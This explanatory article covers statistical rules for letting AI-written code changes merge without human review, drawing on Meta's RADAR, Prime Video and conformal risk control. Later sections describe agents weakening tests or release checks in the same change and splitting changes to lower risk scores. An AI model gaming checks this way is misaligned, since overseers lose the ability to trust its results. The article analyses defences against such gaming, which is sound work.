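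### Failure rate against coverage

The method comes from selective prediction, in which a model answers the cases it is likely to get right and abstains on the rest. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe such a system by its coverage (the share of cases it accepts) and its error rate on those cases. A plot of error rate against coverage shows how much accuracy the system gains by abstaining more often. One of their image classifiers was wrong on about 6.5% of all images. When they limited the error rate on accepted images to 1%, with 99.9% confidence, it accepted 79% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

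For code, the company scores each change by its predicted risk, accepts changes below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. Take the invented company's 720 changes that passed the automated checks. Suppose 90 of the 180 changes that reviewers refused contained a fault, and the rest were duplicates or unwanted. With the 27 that failed after merging, 117 of the 720 were wrong. If the score ranks changes well, the results might look like this:

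| Safest changes accepted | Coverage | Accepted per week | Failures | Failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 25 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 42% | 75 | 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 400 | 56% | 100 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 500 | 69% | 125 | 20 | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| 720 | 100% | 180 | 117 | 16% | 19% |

The upper bound b for f failures among n accepted changes is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 5%, summed over j from 0 to f

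With a limit of 1%, the company's risk-bounded throughput is 75 changes a week. A limit of 3% would allow 100 a week. Accepting only the safest 100 changes would not meet the 1% limit, even though none of them failed, because 100 changes are too few to show that the failure rate is within the limit.

All of this depends on how well the score ranks changes. If it ranked them at random, about 16% of accepted changes would fail at every level of coverage, and the company could not accept any under a 1% limit. An agent's own confidence is usually a poor score, and an AI reviewer's approval can be too. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) found that a language model asked once to judge each answer approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong ones, although most of those answers were to ordinary benchmark questions.

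### Testing the rule

The 0.99% bound is valid only if the company set the threshold before looking at these 720 changes, for example by using the previous month's results. If it tried several thresholds on these changes and kept the one with no failures, its choice would partly reflect luck.

Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the steps of their search for the best threshold. The search repeatedly halves the range, which takes 10 steps for 720 changes, so each bound has to hold with 99.5% confidence. After 300 changes without a failure, the company could conclude only that the failure rate is below 1.75%. It would need 528 such changes to show that the rate is below 1%.

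*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a method that lets the company test each threshold at the full 5%. The company lists its thresholds in a fixed order before seeing the data, tests them in that order and stops at the first one whose upper bound is above the limit. It can use any threshold that passed before then. Starting with the strictest rule in the table would end the test immediately, because its upper bound is 3%, so the company should start with a rule that it expects to accept at least 299 changes.

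The company also has to count failures before reviewers filter them out. Merging everything without review would give a failure rate of 16%, but the company might estimate 5% if it looked only at the 540 merged changes, of which 27 failed. A change that merged only after a reviewer corrected it should also count as a failure, because nobody would correct it under the new rule.

Tests alone are not enough to identify the failures. *More Effort or a Different Model?* reports that stronger tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 agent-written patches that had passed a benchmark's original tests. If the company labelled its past changes by whether they passed the weaker tests, it would treat wrong changes as evidence that its rule was safe.

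One way to collect the evidence is to run the rule silently while people continue to review everything. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes such a period, in which an AI agent classified each change as high or low risk without affecting who reviewed it. Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the agent's prompt until the classifications were accurate enough. However, Vercel compared the classifications with its own assessments of risk, and a team can share its agent's mistakes about which changes are safe.

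Once the invented company starts using its rule, reviewers no longer have to read the 300 changes, which saves 150 of their 360 hours. A limit of 0.1% would be much harder to meet, because the company would need 2,995 accepted changes without a failure. Collecting them at 75 a week would take about 40 weeks, and the company would then have to wait 30 days to see whether the last ones fail. It would probably have changed its agent by then.

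### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control also uses past cases to set a threshold, but its guarantee is different. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give each of n past cases a loss between 0 and a maximum B. Their method then picks the least strict rule for which

(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the limit, and the extra B allows for the next case having the largest possible loss. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α, provided that a stricter rule never increases the loss on any case and that the past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their probabilities.

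Suppose the loss is 1 when the rule accepts a wrong change and 0 otherwise. With 720 past changes and a limit of 1%, the rule may accept up to six wrong changes, because (6 + 1)/721 is just under 1%. But the limit applies to all proposed changes, including those the rule sends to a reviewer, so if the rule accepts 420 changes and six are wrong, the error rate among accepted changes is 1.4%.

The failure rate among accepted changes doesn't meet the method's conditions, because a stricter rule can raise it. If a rule accepts 300 changes and three fail, the rate is 1%. A stricter rule might accept only 100 changes, including the same three failures, for a rate of 3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the original method can exceed its limit by almost any amount in such cases.

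Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to selective prediction. The error rate may exceed the limit by up to

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the risk ranking when any single case is removed from the data. If K averages 1, the excess for the invented company is about 0.27 percentage points. The algebra appears to require dividing this excess by the coverage, but Angelopoulos's stated bound leaves that step out. With that division, the excess at 42% coverage would be 0.66 points, so the 1% limit would become about 1.7%.

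Both conformal guarantees also hold only on average. If many companies set their thresholds this way, their average loss would stay within the limit, but some companies would exceed it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes et al., 2026) describes conformal risk control as guaranteeing the limit with a stated confidence, but the original paper doesn't give that guarantee. A company that needs to be 95% sure that its own rule stays within the limit should use the binomial bound from the table or the procedure in *Learn then Test*.

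The exchangeability assumption is also easy to break. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) point out in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that selecting cases can break it unless the selection treats old and new cases the same way. Acting on the results can break it too, for example if developers learn what the rule accepts and write their requests to fit. Researchers have begun to apply conformal risk control to agents as well as classifiers. *CORA* (2026), for example, aims to limit the rate of harmful actions by agents that operate phone apps.

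The extra B in the formula makes rare disasters hard to cover. Suppose the company measures loss in hours of work, the worst failure could take 20,000 hours to repair, and the limit is half an hour per change. With 720 past changes, B/(n + 1) is about 28 hours, so no rule that could allow such a failure would meet the limit, even if every past change had been perfect.

### Meta's Diff Risk Score

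*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely a code change is to cause a severe incident. Meta developed the score to replace code freezes, in which it stopped most changes during periods such as holidays to avoid outages. The version in use at the time of the paper was a regression model based on features such as the number of files modified, the author's experience with them and whether earlier changes to them had caused incidents. Abreu and colleagues also trained language models on past changes, including the code itself.

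They tested the models on past changes by measuring what share of incidents Meta would have prevented by holding back the riskiest ones. Holding back changes at random would prevent 10% of incidents for every 10% of changes held back. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent figure of about two outages per thousand changes. The right-hand column below combines that figure with the test results for the best language model.

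| Changes held back | Incidents caught, regression model | Incidents caught, best language model | Incidents per 100,000 changes let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 200 |
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26% | 155 |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42% | 128 |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 89% | 45 |

The table gives a rough curve of failure rate against coverage. Letting through only the safest half of changes cuts the incident rate by more than three-quarters, while letting through the safest 90% cuts it by about a third. When Meta holds back the riskiest 10%, more than 99% of the changes it delays would not have caused an incident.

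Meta (2025) reports that risk scoring allowed more than 10,000 changes to land during one sensitive period in 2024, with "minimal production impact". A full freeze would have blocked all of them. The changes still went through the usual human review.

### RADAR

RADAR uses the same score to decide which changes can skip human review. Its rules depend on where a change came from. Scripts that make the same fixed edit everywhere need approval only once, and their individual changes skip both the risk score and the AI review. RADAR is stricter with changes from RACER, Meta's coding agent, which works from prepared prompts called runbooks. Each runbook covers one kind of task, such as removing unused code or fixing broken tests. Adams and colleagues describe the stages for these changes:

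1. The change must come from an approved runbook and must not touch excluded code. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. It also blocks any whose name includes certain words, such as "test", so that agents don't alter the test systems unsupervised.
2. The runbook must have a clean record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes.
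3. The risk score must be low enough. Trusted runbooks can merge changes from the safest 50%, and other AI sources from the safest 20%. For changes written by people, the default is the safest 5%.
4. An AI reviewer must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, and find no sign of a bug, security problem or other risk.
5. The runbook must be under its daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. The change then merges after a delay.

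Organisations within Meta can adjust these settings, and one organisation effectively turns off the risk score for AI-written changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

The strength of the 60-day record depends on how many changes a runbook makes. At 10 a day, it would make 600, and 600 changes without an incident show only that the incident rate is below 0.5%, which is more than twice the average of about 0.2% for all changes at Meta. A runbook with an average incident rate would have a 30% chance of making 600 changes without an incident, so if Meta has many runbooks, some will have clean records by luck. At 2,000 changes a day, a clean record would put the rate below 0.0025%.

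The results so far look very good. Adams and colleagues report that the 535,000 changes RADAR reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents, but they don't publish the underlying rates. These comparisons include the 38% of changes that RADAR reviewed but didn't land. If all the reverts and incidents came from the changes it did land, the rates for those changes would be about 1.6 times as high, or roughly half the revert rate and one thirty-first the incident rate of other changes.

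Neither comparison shows how RADAR affected safety, because Meta chose these changes for their low risk. The 2024 figures suggest how much that selection could matter. When the best language model split changes into a safer and a riskier half, the riskier half had about eight times the incident rate, even though both halves were reviewed the same way. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and favours simple edits, which would widen the gap. Meta could randomly assign eligible changes to RADAR or a human reviewer to find out whether skipping review causes more failures. Adams and colleagues do report that domain experts examined every incident, apparently concluding that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

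Meta also moved the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, which looks like a search for more throughput at an acceptable risk. RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.3%, but the paper doesn't give the rate before the move. The revert and incident rates cover the whole period, so they could hide a rise in failures after the move. Other parts of the system may also have changed at the same time.

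Meta has enough data to test much lower limits than a small company could. If 0.2% of other changes cause incidents, and the rate for changes reviewed by RADAR is one-fiftieth of that, the 535,290 changes RADAR reviewed would include about 21 that caused incidents. The 95% upper bound would be about 6 incidents per 100,000 changes. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, and at that rate Meta could collect this much evidence in about three weeks. The invented company would need more than a century to accept that many changes.

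Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human review. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that human-reviewed changes took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of 70% or 77%. Time spent in review fell by 35%.

### Prime Video's risk model

Amazon's Prime Video has a similar problem during live sports, when it blocks all changes to avoid interrupting the broadcast. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh et al., 2026) describes a model built to identify risky changes. The model uses only information about the change itself, such as the code's complexity and the style rules it breaks, so it also works for new projects and doesn't need data about individual developers.

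The test set had 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not. The model flagged 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. From these figures, it would have let through about 2,850 of the 2,980 changes, a coverage of 96%. About 32 of those, or 1.1%, would have been risky, compared with 5% of the full set. That rate would narrowly miss a 1% limit, and its upper confidence bound would be about 1.5%.

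Asking a language model to judge the risk directly was much less effective. Given a few examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught nearly as many risky changes but flagged far more safe ones, so it would have let through only about 75%.

Kurup and colleagues had not yet used the model in production, and they intend it to flag changes for human review. They split the data at random, so the model could train on later changes and be tested on earlier ones. In production it would have to predict the outcomes of future changes, which is usually harder. Amazon's 5% and Meta's 0.2% come from different definitions of an incident and different ways of collecting changes, so the results don't show which company's model is better.

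### Acceptance without review at other companies

Several companies now let AI approve some changes. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), the PyTorch machine-learning project has an open-source system modelled on RADAR that can approve its maintainers' changes. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that more than 19% of the company's changes merge with no human reviewer, and that downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while its productivity doubled. But the downtime figure covers all changes, so the changes that people still reviewed could account for the fall.

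Automated systems authorised only 54 merges, or 0.07%, in the public projects studied in *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026). Cursor can let an agent approve changes below a risk threshold, but *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) lists this option as off by default.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how the Anthropic team looks for the least human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents. The goal is sensible, but a small team could easily miss an increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5%, it would need about 6,100 changes before reducing review and another 6,100 after.

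### How the number can mislead

Splitting changes inflates this measure, like other counts of changes, and also makes the failure limit easier to meet. If a rule accepts 300 changes and three fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.6%, which is over the 1% limit. If the agent splits each change into five and each fault is in only one part, the upper bound falls to 0.5%, and the company appears to accept 375 changes a week. Counting each task once, and as a failure if any part fails, would prevent this.

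Splitting a change can also lower its risk scores. Liu and colleagues show a warning from Meta's review tool that recommends splitting a large change into smaller ones. If the score depends heavily on size, five parts of a dangerous change could each get a low score. In Prime Video's data, code complexity predicted risk much better than the number of lines changed, so a score based on complexity might be harder to lower this way.

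An agent can exceed its error limit when the mix of tasks changes, even if it is no worse at any of them. Salem and colleagues tested this with language models answering multiple-choice questions, using a single confidence threshold for all of them. When the mix of question types shifted moderately, the models exceeded their error limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting separate thresholds by subject and difficulty eliminated the violations for two of the three models on one set of questions, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, separate thresholds sometimes led a model to answer nothing.

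The invented company would have the same problem. If its 300 accepted changes include 30 database migrations and none of them failed, it can conclude only that fewer than 9.5% of migrations fail. To be 95% confident that five kinds of task all have failure rates below 1%, it would need 459 changes of each kind without a failure. A small company may have to keep reviewing its less common tasks.

A rule is also unreliable if the agent can alter the checks that the rule depends on. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined changes in which agents modified both an application and the systems that test or release it, and found that between 43.1% and 56.2% merged without human inspection. If an agent weakens a test in the same change as the code it covers, code that should fail can pass. A person should therefore review any change to the tests, the risk model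 or the acceptance rule.

Replacing a model can unintentionally have the same effect. Stark writes that the software company Ona treats a new AI model in its automatic reviewer as a material change to its approval policy, so a senior manager must approve it. The rule also needs retesting with each new reviewer or coding agent.

### Random audits and staged release

When a company stops reviewing accepted changes, it also stops learning about the faults its reviewers would have found. It can keep learning by having a reviewer check a random sample of accepted changes before they merge. The sample has to be random because a reviewer who picks suspicious changes will find more faults per change than the average across all accepted changes.

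Suppose the invented company audits a quarter of its 75 accepted changes a week. That takes about 9 hours of review, compared with 37.5 hours for all of them. Confirming the 1% limit would take 16 weeks, because it requires 299 audits with no failures found. Audits can reveal a serious problem much sooner. If a new model raised the failure rate to 10%, and the auditors recognised every fault, they would have an 86% chance of finding at least one in the first week.

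The company can also audit risky changes more often, as long as its calculation accounts for the different audit rates. If it audits half of the changes near the threshold and a tenth of the others, it counts each fault found in the first group as two and each fault found in the second as ten.

VirtusLab, a consultancy, suggests that someone should look at all the changes merged automatically in the previous 24 hours every morning for the first 90 days. This could catch early problems with a new rule, but many faults take longer than a day to appear.

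Companies can also introduce the rule in stages. After its silent trial, Vercel showed engineers each classification and its reasons, and let them mark mistakes. It let the agent approve low-risk changes only after that. Engineers could still ask for a human review of any change.

Staged release limits the harm from faults that get through. The company gives a new version to a small share of its users first, watches for errors and extends it to everyone only if it finds none. If the first stage covered 1% of users and revealed 80% of serious faults, the average serious fault would affect about 21% of users (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%) instead of all of them. Nearly all the remaining harm would come from faults that the first stage misses, so better monitoring would help more than a smaller first group. In a podcast about its releases, Meta (2026) warns that monitoring signals can be so noisy that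 people dismiss a real problem as a random glitch.

Staged release works poorly for harm that nobody can undo, such as a leak of private data, because even the first 1% of users may be too many. Setting a separate limit for each level of severity handles this better than using a single average. The hypothetical company could allow minor faults in 5% of accepted changes and incidents in 1%, and exclude any change that could destroy or expose customers' data. Its 300 clean changes are enough evidence for the first two limits, but far too few to estimate the risk of an event that might happen once in 10,000 changes.
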